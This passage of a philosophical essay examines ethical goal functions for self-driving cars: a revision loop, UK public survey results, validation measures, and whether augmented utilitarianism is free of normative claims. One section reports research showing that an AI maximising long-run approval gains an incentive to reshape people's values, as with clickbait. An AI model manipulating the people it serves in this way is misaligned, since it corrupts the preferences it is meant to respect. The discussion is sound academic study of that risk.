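Predicting over a million votes in a fraction of a second is impractical, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the visitors' weights into a single summary model. They proved that, under the assumptions of that model, the option with the highest average score also wins under the Borda count and many other common voting rules. The car can therefore calculate one weighted sum instead of holding an election. The function by Gros and colleagues is also a weighted sum, but here the weights come from an average of individual models.

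That average has its own bias, because it gives more influence to people who choose more consistently. As in the logit model, the more consistently a person chooses, the larger their weights. Someone who always spares the younger person gets a larger weight on age than someone who usually does, even if both care equally about age and the second person is just less attentive. Ana similarly gained influence by making her form functions steeper.

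Individual models also need more data. Moral Machine visitors supplied about 14 comparisons each on average, and participants in the vehicle study supplied 24 each, so any estimate of one person's weights is rough. Gros and colleagues chose a single logit model partly because more flexible models need larger samples. For future work, they suggest either using a mixed logit model, which estimates how weights vary across the population, or dividing people into groups with similar values and giving each group its own function. Either would describe the disagreement better, but a car can perform only one manoeuvre, so it would still need a rule for choosing between the groups.

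## Revising the function and checking it

A function estimated from 87 people's answers will contain mistakes, and even a good one may go out of date. Aliman and Kester therefore treat every ethical goal function as provisional. They call the cycle of writing, deploying, observing and revising it a "socio-technological feedback loop".

### How the loop works

Speed limits are one example of what the loop has to handle. Reed and colleagues report that some respondents to the Law Commission's consultation would never let an automated car exceed the limit. Others would allow it briefly, for example to finish overtaking before an oncoming vehicle arrives. One suggestion was a maximum of 5 or 10 seconds. With an ethical goal function, the car would instead calculate which speed has the highest utility, given the collision risk, the road, the weather and the other road users.

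Combining the proposals of Reed and colleagues with those in Aliman and Kester's 2022 chapter gives a loop with six steps:

1. **An international body agrees the format.** Reed and colleagues suggest the United Nations forum that already discusses road traffic safety. With a common format, a car can switch to another country's function when it crosses the border.
2. **A national ministry supplies the numbers.** Researchers first develop the function and test it in simulations, with feedback from the public. An elected minister then takes responsibility for the values. In the UK, this could be the transport secretary.
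3. **Manufacturers build cars that follow the function.** They test the cars' safety and security before deployment and throughout their working lives.
4. **The cars drive and keep records.** These include counterfactuals, which describe what the car expected from the options it rejected. A record might show that staying within the limit would have made a head-on collision more likely.
5. **Courts and the public judge the results.** Courts can use the records after a crash, and the public can object to what it sees on the road.
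6. **Legislators revise the function.** If the cars behave in ways the community won't accept, legislators can change the numbers or withdraw permission for the cars to operate.

The two proposals differ on the second step. In Aliman and Kester's diagram of the loop, the organisation that operates the machine fills in the function, within limits set by law. Reed and colleagues give that job to government. Government is the safer choice because an operator has a stake in how the review turns out.

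### Who answers for what

In this scheme, society is responsible for the goal and the manufacturer for how the car pursues it. Reed and colleagues reject a proposal to let passengers choose among altruistic, impartial and egoistic settings, because an egoistic setting could kill a pedestrian who would have survived under another setting.

The division is useful after a crash. Suppose the car in the braking example mounts the pavement and badly hurts a pedestrian. Investigators can recalculate both scores with the best probabilities available at the time. If mounting the pavement still scores better, the car did what society asked, and any complaint should go to the legislators. But if the manufacturer's own tests indicated a higher risk on the pavement than its model used, and the higher figure would have made the car brake, the manufacturer is at fault.

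Revising the function only works if engineers can change a machine's goal without changing its ability to solve problems, and vice versa. Aliman and Kester call this "orthogonality-based disentanglement". They distinguish it from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that intelligence and final goals can vary freely across all possible agents. Their claim requires the separation to hold for only one type of system, so a single working design would prove it.

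A car that plans by listing manoeuvres and looking up their utilities is such a design, because an engineer can replace the utilities without changing anything else. Aliman and Kester also count deep-learning systems, but these are a harder case because when a network learns to drive by maximising one function, the effects of that function are spread through the whole network. Changing the function would probably require retraining the network and repeating the safety tests.

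Even in the planning car, the manufacturer controls some of what the goal means in practice. The function may give great weight to children, but the manufacturer's software determines which shapes in the camera image count as children. The public may give a high score to climbing the kerb at walking pace, but that score has no effect if the planner only evaluates braking and swerving. A regulator who can't inspect the list of manoeuvres can't tell whether a bad decision came from the societal utility function or the manufacturer's software, so I think Reed and colleagues are too optimistic when they say that regulators need not understand AI or utility functions.

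### What the public told the Ethical Roads project

Reed and colleagues did not explain in 2021 how a community's views would get into the function, and the Ethical Roads project tried to find out. *Self-driving but guided by people* (Reed, Houghton and colleagues, 2023) describes a UK survey and two London workshops about an imaginary self-driving bus for 12 passengers. The survey produced 1,502 usable responses, mostly from people recruited through Facebook. Respondents rated their agreement with 30 statements on a scale from 0 to 10. Here are six of the averages.

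| What the bus or its operator should do | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Share data with government investigators after a crash | 8.94 |
| Obey the rules of the road even if this holds up traffic | 7.68 |
| Break the rules to avoid a collision | 7.32 |
| Avoid a pedestrian who steps out, even at some risk to passengers | 6.96 |
| Put passengers first in an unavoidable collision with another vehicle | 5.23 |
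| Take more risks to make up for lost time | 3.39 |

The 15 workshop participants discussed similar scenarios for about three hours. The researchers used the survey and workshops to identify five "ethical red lines" with broad support. Self-driving vehicles should improve road safety, operate within a clear legal framework, take no risks to save time or money, protect all road users equally, and share data with bodies such as insurers and the police, subject to privacy law.

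These principles are reasonable, but a car can't calculate with them yet. Taken literally, a ban on risking anything to save time would stop the bus from running, since driving faster than walking pace already trades some safety for time. Workshop participants noticed a version of this problem, and one described a human bus driver who had to edge out at a blocked junction because the bus would otherwise never have moved.

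Survey respondents and workshop participants also disagreed about breaking rules. Respondents tended to favour it when it would prevent a collision or let an ambulance through, whereas workshop participants considered obeying the rules essential. The scenarios may explain some of this disagreement. The first workshop exercise was about a bus running late for the theatre, and survey respondents didn't want the bus to break rules for convenience either. But the scenarios don't explain the disagreement about ambulances, since most participants in the second workshop opposed jumping a red light for one.

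In the project's report, Reed and colleagues conclude that on many topics people's views are too diverse for them to agree on a mathematical description of how the vehicles should behave. Equation 2 requires agreement on a procedure, not on everyone's weights, so this conclusion is less damaging to Aliman and Kester than it sounds. The conflict between survey and workshop is more troubling for the feedback loop. A ministry that used a survey for one revision and workshops for the next could reverse its rule on ambulances even though nobody had changed their mind.

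Averages can also hide changes in individual opinions. At the start and end of each workshop, participants rated from 1 to 10 how convinced they were that self-driving services would benefit them and their community. In the first workshop the average was 5.88 both times, although five of the eight participants changed their ratings. One went up by three points, and another, a teenager, went down by two after hearing how hard regulation would be.

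### A yardstick chosen in advance

The validation measure is agreed in advance, which is sensible because it stops those in charge from later picking whichever measure makes them look best. Aliman and Kester suggest using well-being, satisfaction with the AI system over time, or how strongly people perceive an agent to be harming a victim.

But choosing a measure requires the same sort of value judgement as writing the function. In an invented example, a town reviews its automated cars after a year and finds these results.

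| Measure | Before | After | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries to all road users | 100 | 80 | Success |
| Serious injuries to pedestrians | 20 | 30 | Failure |
| Average satisfaction, out of 10 | 6.0 | 6.8 | Success |

If the town chose the first measure, it decided in advance that fewer injuries to other people could make up for more injuries to pedestrians. The review can't show that this was a mistake, because the measure it uses already includes that decision.

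If the validation measure is the same as the function's final goal, the review tests whether the cars achieved the goal but not whether the goal was worth achieving. If the measure is different, society has a second goal, and somebody has to explain why it should overrule the first. There can be a good practical reason, for example when citizens score manoeuvres and researchers look at well-being later. The review might then show that the manoeuvres people preferred are making them worse off. Correcting the function on that basis would still depend on the chosen definition of well-being.

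Effects can also be hard to detect. A country's well-being depends on jobs, health and much else, so the effect of how cars overtake will probably be too small to find. Injuries are easier to attribute, but they may be too rare. In the example at the start, the chance of a severe injury was 12% on the pavement and 5% with braking. If a fleet faces that choice 200 times a year, mounting the pavement should cause about 24 severe injuries a year and braking about 10, a difference that would be easy to detect. If it faces the choice five times a year, the expected numbers after four years are 2.4 and 1, which are too close to tell apart.

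Satisfaction with the cars is therefore the most practical candidate. A ministry can measure it every year, and it clearly concerns the cars.

### When the judges change

Satisfaction can rise without any improvement in the cars. Suppose a town's automated cars pass its 100 cyclists closely, and this doesn't change over the years. At first, sixty nervous cyclists rate the cars 2 out of 10 and forty confident ones rate them 6, so the average is 3.6. If the nervous cyclists get used to the close passes and raise their rating to 5, the average rises to 5.4. If they give up cycling instead, a survey of the remaining cyclists gives an average of 6.

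Something similar could happen with speeding. Some of the consultation's respondents worried that any tolerance above the limit would become the new limit in practice. Suppose a function lets cars drive at 33 mph in a 30 mph zone to keep up with traffic. Other drivers get used to 33, so people in the next survey call it normal, and the revised function allows 36. Each revision would reflect opinion at the time, although the first respondents might have rejected 36.

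Aliman and Kester's strategy includes a change in the people who make moral judgements. Their "utopia 2" is a stable society in which high well-being makes people's moral judgements more alike. They think it might eventually develop into "utopia 1", where every person and machine acts in line with everyone's ethical intuitions.

Aliman and Kester reason from the law of requisite variety, a principle of cybernetics that a system needs as many kinds of response as it faces kinds of problem. Designers can match the variety in people's moral judgements by adding inputs to the function, as augmented utilitarianism does. Aliman and Kester also suggest reducing the variety of the judgements by making well-being the final goal.

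The function would fit people's judgements better if designers revised it or if people changed their minds, but only revising it makes the function more accurate. Suppose the function gives a manoeuvre 0.8 and the average citizen gives it 0.5. The gap of 0.3 disappears if designers lower the function's score to 0.5 or if citizens come to think the manoeuvre deserves 0.8. Reviewers who measure only the gap would count both as equal successes.

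A change in the judges isn't always suspicious. Many drivers resented compulsory seat belts and later accepted them, partly because they saw that belts saved lives. Aliman and Kester want to bring about convergence through better lives, which is much more attractive than propaganda. But a reviewer still needs evidence beyond people's approval to tell whether they have learned something or merely got used to something.

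### The earlier self or the later one

Carroll, Foote and colleagues formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They start from the standard model of a machine that acts in steps and receives a reward R(s, a, s′) for each transition. They then add θ, the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates events. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same person can score the same event differently at different times.

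This is close to Aliman and Kester's U_x(s, a, s′), which also depends on the perceiver's state of mind. The important addition is a rule for what happens next:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a leads to the new situation s′ and the new cognitive state θ′. The machine's actions can therefore change the person who evaluates them. Aliman and Kester allow for judgements that change over time, but their equations don't include the machine as a cause of the change.

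Suppose a town must choose either patient or pushy cars for three years. Residents initially rate a year of patient driving 6 and a year of pushy driving 3. After one year with pushy cars, they adapt, and their ratings change to 4 for patient driving and 8 for pushy driving. Patient cars don't change their values. The best choice depends on which values we use to score the three years.

| Values used for scoring | Patient cars | Pushy cars | Choice |
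|---|---|---|---|
| Those held at the time | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 3 + 8 + 8 = 19 | Pushy |
| Those held at the start | 18 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | Patient |
| Those held at the end | 18 | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 | Pushy |

Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best according to every set of values people could come to hold. The result also depends on the planning period. Over two years, scoring by the values held at the time favours patient cars, by 12 to 11. A third year gives the pushy cars time to benefit from having changed people. Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a machine that maximises these scores over a long enough period will always have an incentive to influence people. Short periods aren't a complete solution, because a machine that plans only one step ahead doesn't account for the later harm its influence does. Their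 example is clickbait, which gets an immediate click but later loses the user's trust.

Using people's initial values protects them from this kind of adaptation, but it can also preserve their mistakes. A therapy chatbot that served a patient's original values might encourage the unhealthy thinking he came with. Using initial values can even change people for the worse by their own later standards. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so a machine serving that ambition pushes him into a life he then hates.

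Carroll and colleagues examine five more objectives:

- **Natural values.** The machine uses the values people would have had without it. This gives up on helping people to improve their values beyond that.
- **No influence.** The machine uses people's values at the time but must leave the development of those values unchanged. This may rule out nearly every useful action.
- **One step at a time.** The machine ignores the future, and so has the clickbait problem.
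- **Privileged values.** The machine uses the one set of values that somebody has identified as correct, as in Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. Somebody has to identify it.
- **Unambiguous improvement.** The machine acts only if every set of values that people could come to hold rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. If several policies pass, it chooses one that can't be improved for one set of values without making it worse for another.

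The last objective is the most cautious about whose values to trust, but it often rules out every change. Suppose that without automated cars, traffic in the town would score 5 a year by either set of values, or 15 over three years. Patient cars would score 18 over the same period by the original values but 12 by the adapted ones. Pushy cars would score 9 by the original values and 24 by the adapted ones. Each option scores below 15 by one set of values, so the objective rules out both.

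Most readers probably sided with the original residents. But suppose the "pushy" cars always gave way to children, and drivers disliked them for a year before coming to think that children should have priority. All the numbers could be the same, yet many people would now side with the later residents. Carroll and colleagues use their own examples to make the general point that we may not be able to tell from the mathematics alone which influence is legitimate. Recording people's cognitive state as part of the situation s doesn't help either, because somebody still has to decide which state's evaluation counts.

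The model needs one adjustment to fit the feedback loop, because an automated car with an ethical goal function follows fixed numbers between revisions and doesn't try to maximise satisfaction at the next review. It resembles a machine that serves the values people held at the start, except that each revision sets a new start. The car therefore has no direct incentive to win people over. But a ministry that keeps functions with good reviews and replaces the others will tend to keep functions that people have adapted to, even if nobody intended the adaptation. Carroll and colleagues similarly warn that, under periodic retraining, people whose wants a machine has changed may ask for more of the same.

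### What elections have that the loop lacks

If a society never revised its function, the values of the first judges would govern everyone after them. Revision lets later people apply their own values, and it lets engineers remove plain errors, such as a priority for adults over children that arose by chance in a small survey.

Defenders of the loop can also point out that elections have the same weakness. Governments influence voters through schools, laws and public spending, and voters get used to policies they once opposed, yet few people conclude that elections should stop. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways, even though everyone's values change and nobody has a complete theory of whose values should count.

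I find this a persuasive case for revisions, but elections correct mistakes partly because voters can compare a government with its rivals. People in a town with one function see only the results of that function, though regional variation could give them a comparison. If cars in one country gave way more readily than cars in a neighbouring country, the two countries could compare injuries, and visitors who hadn't adapted to the local cars could describe what they were like. Aliman and Kester also suggest letting functions based on different moral views compete in simulations. A ministry could keep the original judgements and people's reasons for them, so that later reviewers could tell whether the cars had been brought closer to public opinion or people had got used to them.

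Ministers are also accountable for many other policies. A voter who dislikes how automated cars treat cyclists may still vote for the government because of its tax policy, so a general election is weak evidence of what voters think about any one number in the function. A separate public review of the function would give clearer evidence.

Choosing how often to hold such a review is difficult because short intervals limit the harm a bad function can do, but other road users need time to learn how the cars behave. Reed and colleagues cite a study in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be hit from behind, probably in part because of when and where they stopped at junctions. A revision that improved the cars' behaviour in principle could cause crashes until other road users got used to it.

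## Whether the framework is free of normative claims

Someone has to choose the final goal, the judges and the validation measure, and each choice requires a moral judgement. Aliman and Kester nevertheless call augmented utilitarianism non-normative, because they don't intend it to specify what people ought to do. Gros likewise presents it as a meta-ethical framework in her 2026 thesis. If they are right, a government could use the framework without first defending a moral theory.

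### A form with blank fields

Aliman and Kester described augmented utilitarianism in 2022 as an "empty structured scaffold left blank". It has spaces for facts about the perceiver, the agent, the action and the patient. An individual user decides which spaces to fill and how, but the law should limit the choice for machines in public places. The values can come from a moral theory, legal rules, the Sustainable Development Goals or a weighted mixture. The format can hold harmful values as well as good ones, and it works the same way whether or not the user thinks they are objectively true.

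Aliman and Kester don't claim that the framework's starting point is true either. They follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that all knowledge is fallible and that nobody can prove a starting point right. In their view, a society needs only a reasonable, well-tried starting point and a way to revise it. They also distinguish what people think they ought to do themselves from what they want a machine to do. For example, a woman might think she ought to lie to protect a friend but not want a chatbot to lie for anybody.

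This is a good defence of the format, but the framework does exclude some moral views. Aliman and Kester rule out classical utilitarian functions for high-stakes uses because they think formal inconsistencies make such functions unsafe. But total utilitarianism is consistent, since it ranks every population by a single sum and its rankings therefore cannot be circular. Most people object instead to the Repugnant Conclusion, which it implies. A society of convinced total utilitarians would accept that conclusion, but it still could not use its own morality in the framework. Excluding that morality requires a normative premise, for example that no machine should act on a ranking that most of humanity finds repugnant.

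### What the condition does

In 2019, Aliman and Kester wrote that the framework helps to identify what a society should want an agent to do *if* it wants to maximise expected utility. Immanuel Kant called statements of this kind hypothetical imperatives. "If you want to catch the 8:15 train, you should leave at 8:00" can just mean that leaving at 8:00 is how to catch the train. Similarly, a burglar who wants to get in quietly "should" use a glass cutter, but it doesn't follow that he should use one, because he could give up the burglary instead.

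How strict the condition is depends on what "utility" means. If utility is a record of preferences, any society whose preferences satisfy the four axioms already ranks gambles by expected utility, so the condition adds nothing. If utility is a measured good such as well-being, the condition is much stricter. Suppose one transport policy would certainly give people an average well-being of 6 out of 10, and another has an equal chance of giving them 10 or 3. The second has the higher expected well-being, 6.5, but a cautious society might prefer the certain 6. Such a society does not want to maximise expected well-being, so the conditional does not apply to it.

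Suppose a society does meet the condition. For the braking example, the argument runs as follows:

1. The public's scores and the car's probabilities give mounting the pavement an expected utility of 0.848 and braking 0.77.
2. Society wants cars to take the action with the highest expected utility.
3. Therefore, mounting the pavement is what would satisfy society's want.
4. Therefore, the car ought to mount the pavement.

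Lines 1 and 2 are factual claims, and line 3 follows from them. Line 4 doesn't follow without another premise, such as "a car ought to do whatever best satisfies society's wants". We could weaken this premise by limiting it to public roads, or to actions that violate nobody's rights, but any version that implies line 4 has to be normative.

Aliman and Kester can consistently stop at line 3, but anyone who installs the function in a car and defends what it does has to go further. For example, *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) suggests that once legislators have enacted a function, manufacturers facing liability claims could use evidence that their cars followed it.

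Once enacted, the law requires the car to mount the pavement, and a lawyer can state this as a fact without approving of it. But the legislators needed a reason to make cars follow the public's scores, and they could not have found one in more facts about the scores.

### "Perverse", "ideally" and "enhancement"

Aliman and Kester use several evaluative terms. If the framework is non-normative, one should be able to replace them with factual descriptions without losing anything essential to the framework.

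| Term | Factual restatement | What the restatement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A "perverse" plan | A plan that horrifies most people who consider it | That their horror is a good reason to reject it |
| What society "should ideally want" | The action that scores highest on the measure society chose | That this measure should prevail over society's other wants |
| "Ethical enhancement" | People predict their feelings more accurately and show more empathy | That these changes make people morally better |
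| "Aiming to minimise harm" | Functions built from people's judgements tend to reduce harm | That reducing harm is the right aim |

The word "perverse" keeps most of its meaning when read without a normative claim. Aliman and Kester point out that it expresses an emotional reaction, and an engineer can try to avoid that reaction without deciding whether people are right to have it.

"Should ideally want" is harder to restate as a fact. Suppose a society chose well-being as its final goal, but most people still want faster cars after learning that these would slightly reduce well-being. The factual restatement is that slower cars score higher on the measure they chose. They could reply that they have changed their minds about the measure. Anyone who says they *should* want slower cars has to argue that well-being matters more than what they now want.

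The phrase "ethical enhancement" is also normative. Psychologists can measure whether simulations improve people's predictions and increase their empathy. But the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that empathy often makes people favour one visible victim over many invisible ones, so more empathy isn't always a moral improvement.

Aliman and Kester also hope that criticism will produce better moral ideas, as it produces better scientific ones. A black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but it is less clear what observation could refute the claim that slavery is acceptable. The suffering of slaves counts against that claim only if their suffering matters, which is a moral premise.

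The phrase about minimising harm comes from Gros, who applies it to the framework itself. Even restated as a factual claim, it could be false. Under the function estimated for vehicles in 2025, a car would kill someone rather than severely injure them and briefly enter a bus lane. If the framework is meant only to reproduce people's choices, it may not minimise harm. Requiring it to minimise harm whatever those choices imply would add a value that does not come from them.

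### What a good regulator has to model

Aliman and Kester's argument from cybernetics might seem to avoid these problems because it starts from a theorem. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved in 1970 that a good regulator must model what it regulates, and Aliman and Kester infer that a utility function must model people's ethical intuitions to avoid violating them.

In the theorem, a regulator is good if it keeps outcomes as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby show that the simplest regulator of this kind has one fixed response to each state of the system. "Model" means only this correspondence between responses and states. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 °C is a good regulator. A thermostat that keeps the same room at 60 °C, which could kill anyone inside, is just as good in this sense.

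The law of requisite variety, also by Ashby, is similar. Suppose a machine faces 12 kinds of disturbance and has three possible responses. It has to use at least one of them for four or more kinds of disturbance. If the same response to different disturbances always leads to different outcomes, at least four outcomes will occur. To guarantee a single outcome, the machine needs 12 responses. An engineer can use the law to work out how many responses the machine needs, but not which outcome to aim for.

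So the argument supports the conditional conclusion that a machine needs a model of people's moral intuitions if it is supposed to match them. A con artist also needs a good model of his victims' intuitions, because he has to know what will make them trust him. So does the attacker Aliman and Kester imagine, who looks for events that the function scores wrongly. The designer and the attacker can have equally accurate models but want to use them for different purposes.

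Aliman and Kester count a score as wrong when it differs from the "ground truth", the machine-learning term for the answers used to check a system. Here the ground truth is the ethical intuitions of most people in the society. If most people approved of slavery, a function that gave a high score to freeing slaves would therefore be in error, and the "attacker" who exploited the error could be an abolitionist. The definition is useful for measuring agreement with the majority, but a designer who corrects such errors before deployment assumes that the machine ought to agree with the majority.

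### Kim, Donaldson and Hooker on observed values

David Hume pointed out in 1739 that writers on morality often move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Kim, Donaldson and Hooker accuse much of the research on AI values of the same mistake. They develop the criticism in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) and *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021).

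The argument relies on the philosopher Daniel Singer's principle that no valid argument leads from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion. "Few people are honest, so dishonesty is ethical" is therefore invalid. The word "relevantly" excludes conclusions that only attach a normative claim with "or". For example, "few people tell the truth" validly implies "either not everyone tells the truth or deception is ethical", but the premise supports only the first part, so the conclusion gives no support to deception.

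Kim and colleagues use the term "mimetic alignment" for having a machine copy people's behaviour, preferences or survey answers. One of their examples is a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. On a crowded New York street, it could have learned to jostle people instead. The behaviour it learned depended on where its designers trained it, so they had already judged which behaviour was worth copying.

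An engineer could try to close the gap by adding the general premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues accept that this makes the argument valid, but they object that people's behaviour includes a small but significant amount of cheating, which machines should not copy. They also consider the premise self-defeating, because people don't want to have all the values they see in others. In the 2021 paper, they add that the premise only moves the problem to a deeper level, since someone can still ask what justifies it.

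Kim and colleagues consider the system that predicts how Moral Machine visitors would vote. If designers use it to decide what is right, they assume that people collectively gave one option the most points and that the option with the most points is the right thing to do. The first premise is a fact about votes, but the second is a moral claim that the votes can't support. Kim and colleagues compare this to the convention that revised Pennsylvania's constitution in 1837–38, where a vote of 77 to 45 to take the vote away from black men didn't make that decision just.

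Leaving race off the list of attributes doesn't solve the problem. Kim and colleagues argue that a model without it inaccurately describes a prejudiced culture, and that the omission is an ethical choice the designers still have to defend. Society's remaining preferences also need moral scrutiny. The same applies to Aliman and Kester's agreed list of parameters, which can protect a minority, but then the function no longer simply describes people's moral judgements.

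The point about cheating has little force against augmented utilitarianism, because Aliman and Kester distrust inferences from behaviour and ask people for their judgements instead. Someone who cheats on his taxes can still tell a researcher that cheating is wrong. Kim and colleagues also concede that summarising a culture's preferences is not a fallacy if nobody draws moral conclusions from the summary. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* makes a similar point about evolutionary moral psychology, which avoids Hume's problem by studying only what people's moral intuitions are and why they have them.

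Aliman and Kester can therefore reply that they supply the summary and leave the conclusion to legislators. Legislators don't need the broad premise that machines ought to have our values. They could rely on a narrower one, for example that cars on public roads ought to follow rules that a society has adopted fairly and that respect everyone's rights. Such a premise avoids both the cheating and the self-defeat, but it is still normative, and Kim and colleagues are right that someone has to justify it.

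Kim and colleagues' proposal takes its moral principles from philosophical argument and uses surveys to establish the facts to which those principles apply. Suppose an automated car could join a busy road without waiting for a gap. Drivers in some places expect this and make room, but in other places it would cause crashes. Kim and colleagues would use people's views about acceptable driving to predict what will happen, and then ask whether joining would produce the most utility among the actions that pass their other moral tests. In augmented utilitarianism, those views would determine how good the manoeuvre is. Kim and colleagues' proposal also depends on contested principles, and in 2021 they chose not to defend the particular ones they had selected, but it has the advantage that critics know which principles to challenge.

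### Roff on two kinds of "utility"

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that designers can adopt a moral theory without noticing it. She discusses reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. In her view, such a machine reasons like a hedonistic utilitarian, except that it judges each action by how much reward, rather than pleasure, the action will eventually produce.

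Words such as "value" and "utility" make it easy to overlook the step from a mathematical claim to a moral one. An engineer writes a utility function in the mathematical sense and tells the machine to maximise it. People then describe the machine as maximising value, which sounds like a moral achievement. Roff gives the example of a misanthrope who secretly enjoys pinching people. A machine that learned his values perfectly could help him pinch more people, and its accuracy would not make the help morally good.

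Roff considers the objection that mathematical utility and moral utility are different concepts. She replies that although von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility represents preferences, the idea goes back to Bentham, who thought people's desires were connected to their happiness. She concludes that "utility" has the same content in both fields.

This answer is too strong. Using the word "utility" doesn't commit someone to hedonism, just as using the word "atom" doesn't commit a physicist to the old view that atoms are indivisible. A utility function can give 1 to keeping a promise and 0 to breaking it, however unhappy keeping it makes everyone, and a machine that maximised this function would not be a hedonist.

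Roff's warning still applies to Aliman and Kester because of how they use the word "utility." They adapt Bentham's principle of utility by changing what it measures, but a principle that approves or disapproves of actions is normative whatever it measures. They also use "utility" for several things, including a citizen's score for how ethically desirable an event is and the pleasantness a viewer feels during a simulation. Readers can easily mistake a high number in one sense for support for an action in another.

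If engineers called the societal utility function a "public approval score", fewer people would assume that a car maximising it was acting rightly. But the car would still maximise a sum of people's scores, and so make the same trade-offs between the many and the few as utilitarianism.

Roff makes a related point about rights. John Stuart Mill held that having a right means having something society ought to protect for the sake of general utility. Roff objects that rights then depend on what the majority considers important. This is a little unfair to Mill, because a majority can be wrong about what promotes general happiness. The objection is stronger against a function built from people's judgements, where a right gets only as much weight as people give it, unless a legal constraint protects it.

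### Four meanings of "society judges it best"

Suppose a town has a religious majority of 900 people and a minority of 100 who wear distinctive clothes. The town's automated cars can either stop for everyone at crossings or make the minority wait.

| Group | People | Score for stopping for everyone | Score for making the minority wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Minority | 100 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
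| Total | | 550 | 720 |

The function makes the minority wait. If the validation measure is average satisfaction, the cars will probably count as a success at the next review. Whether the cars are acting rightly depends on how society's judgement relates to what is right.

For a relativist, society's approval makes the treatment right in that town. A resident who campaigns against it is then mistaken about what is right there until she persuades enough people to change the result. People elsewhere can still call the treatment wrong by their own standards, but those standards don't apply to the town. Relativism would supply the missing premise most directly, but it fits poorly with what Aliman and Kester write. They don't equate truth with consensus, and they remark in passing that slavery is unethical, without adding "in our society". Their equation 1 also fits relativism about individuals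 better than relativism about societies. Under relativism about individuals, making the minority wait would be right for some perceivers and wrong for others, and the total of 720 would not represent anyone's point of view.

A moral realist thinks that some moral claims are true whatever people believe. On this view, society's approval can be evidence of what is right, and strong evidence when it combines many judgements. If 101 people judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time if each person has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance. The town's 900 people benefit from the policy and may share a prejudice, so their judgements are not independent and may not be reliable. They also know less about what waiting is like than the people who have to wait.

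A realist therefore has a reason to give more weight to reliable judges, which equation 2 does not do. Finding out who is reliable requires an independent standard. Kim and colleagues argue that we can't check whether expert ethicists' intuitions match valid principles until we have identified those principles some other way. Dale and Saad examine a wider challenge in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that natural selection shaped our moral judgements for reasons unrelated to their truth. For example, a tendency to favour one's own group could have helped our ancestors survive even if that tendency isn't justified.

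On an ideal-observer theory, an act is right if people would approve of it under ideal conditions, such as full information and impartiality. If the majority supports the policy because it falsely believes the minority causes most crashes, better information might change the verdict. But a well-informed person might still want the minority to wait because he or she dislikes them. Requiring impartiality would exclude that person's judgement, but whoever adds the requirement has already decided that the minority's interests count equally. Aliman and Kester's simulations could bring people closer to ideal conditions by letting them experience the crossing as members of the minority. The function would still use the judgements people actually make afterwards, so an ideal-observer theory would support it only as far as the simulations achieved those conditions.

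The phrase can also be a political claim about who may decide. The town may have the authority to set rules for its cars and still choose a wrong rule, just as a voter can accept an election result and think the winner's policies unjust. This reading suits a function that legislators enact, and it fits Aliman and Kester's view that any moral model could be mistaken. But a claim to authority is normative, so a framework that relies on this reading is not free of normative claims.

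Political authority also has limits. Kim and colleagues accept that voting may be the best democratic procedure for political decisions but consider it a notoriously flawed moral tool. Many democrats would deny that the town's majority has the authority to make the minority wait at all. Aliman and Kester allow legal rules to constrain the function, and a rule of equal treatment would protect the minority if the majority couldn't repeal it as easily as it changes its scores. Black men in Pennsylvania, for example, regained the vote only in 1870, when the Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution barred every state from denying it because of race.

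## What a full justification would have to establish

Suppose an automated car mounts the pavement to avoid a worse crash and breaks a pedestrian's leg. Investigators find that its sensors worked, its probabilities were sound and it took the option with the highest score. The pedestrian asks the transport minister what entitled the car to hit her. If the minister replies that society had scored that option highest, she can ask four more questions:

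1. Why does society's judgement have authority over what a car does to her?
2. Why did the function use these judges, this final goal and this rule for combining judgements?
3. Why should a car look for the highest score at all, instead of staying within limits such as her right not to be run over on a pavement?
4. Why should she believe that the numbers represent what people judged?

An answer to one question can leave the others open. For example, a parliament with the right to make traffic law may still enact numbers from a faulty survey, and even a perfect survey may record the views of people who had no right to decide.

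In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) think that AI systems working on the scale of a fleet of self-driving cars have to meet the standards we apply to governments. Human drivers hurt people too, but we don't expect a government to justify each driver's choices. Schuster and Kilov explain that human drivers' split-second choices spread risk with a good deal of randomness. If every car in a fleet protects its passengers at the expense of pedestrians, the extra risk to pedestrians becomes part of the transport system.

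They require only a good reason for the pedestrian to accept the decision, not an answer that she could not possibly reject. She might have reason to think the decision was morally correct, as a patient has reason to trust a surgeon. Or she might think it was wrong but accept it for political reasons, as losing voters accept an election result.

Even if everybody agreed on the numbers, a full justification would have to settle whether some acts are wrong whatever the total. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, gives the example of a society that punishes an innocent scapegoat to prevent violence, which could be wrong even if it served the collective interest. Similarly, if a function counts each minute saved as 1 and a death as −1,000,000, and driving slightly faster would save two million passengers a minute each but kill one more cyclist, driving faster gets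 the higher score. Many people accept trades like this when the risk is spread thinly and nobody knows who will die. Far fewer would accept it if the car had to pick out the cyclist in advance. A limit can forbid picking her out whatever the total, while a larger penalty only raises the number of minutes that would justify it. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, notes that moral rules of this kind look attractive as a target for machines, partly because they are popular and comparatively easy to work with technically. A justification would still have to explain why these rules should be chosen over others.

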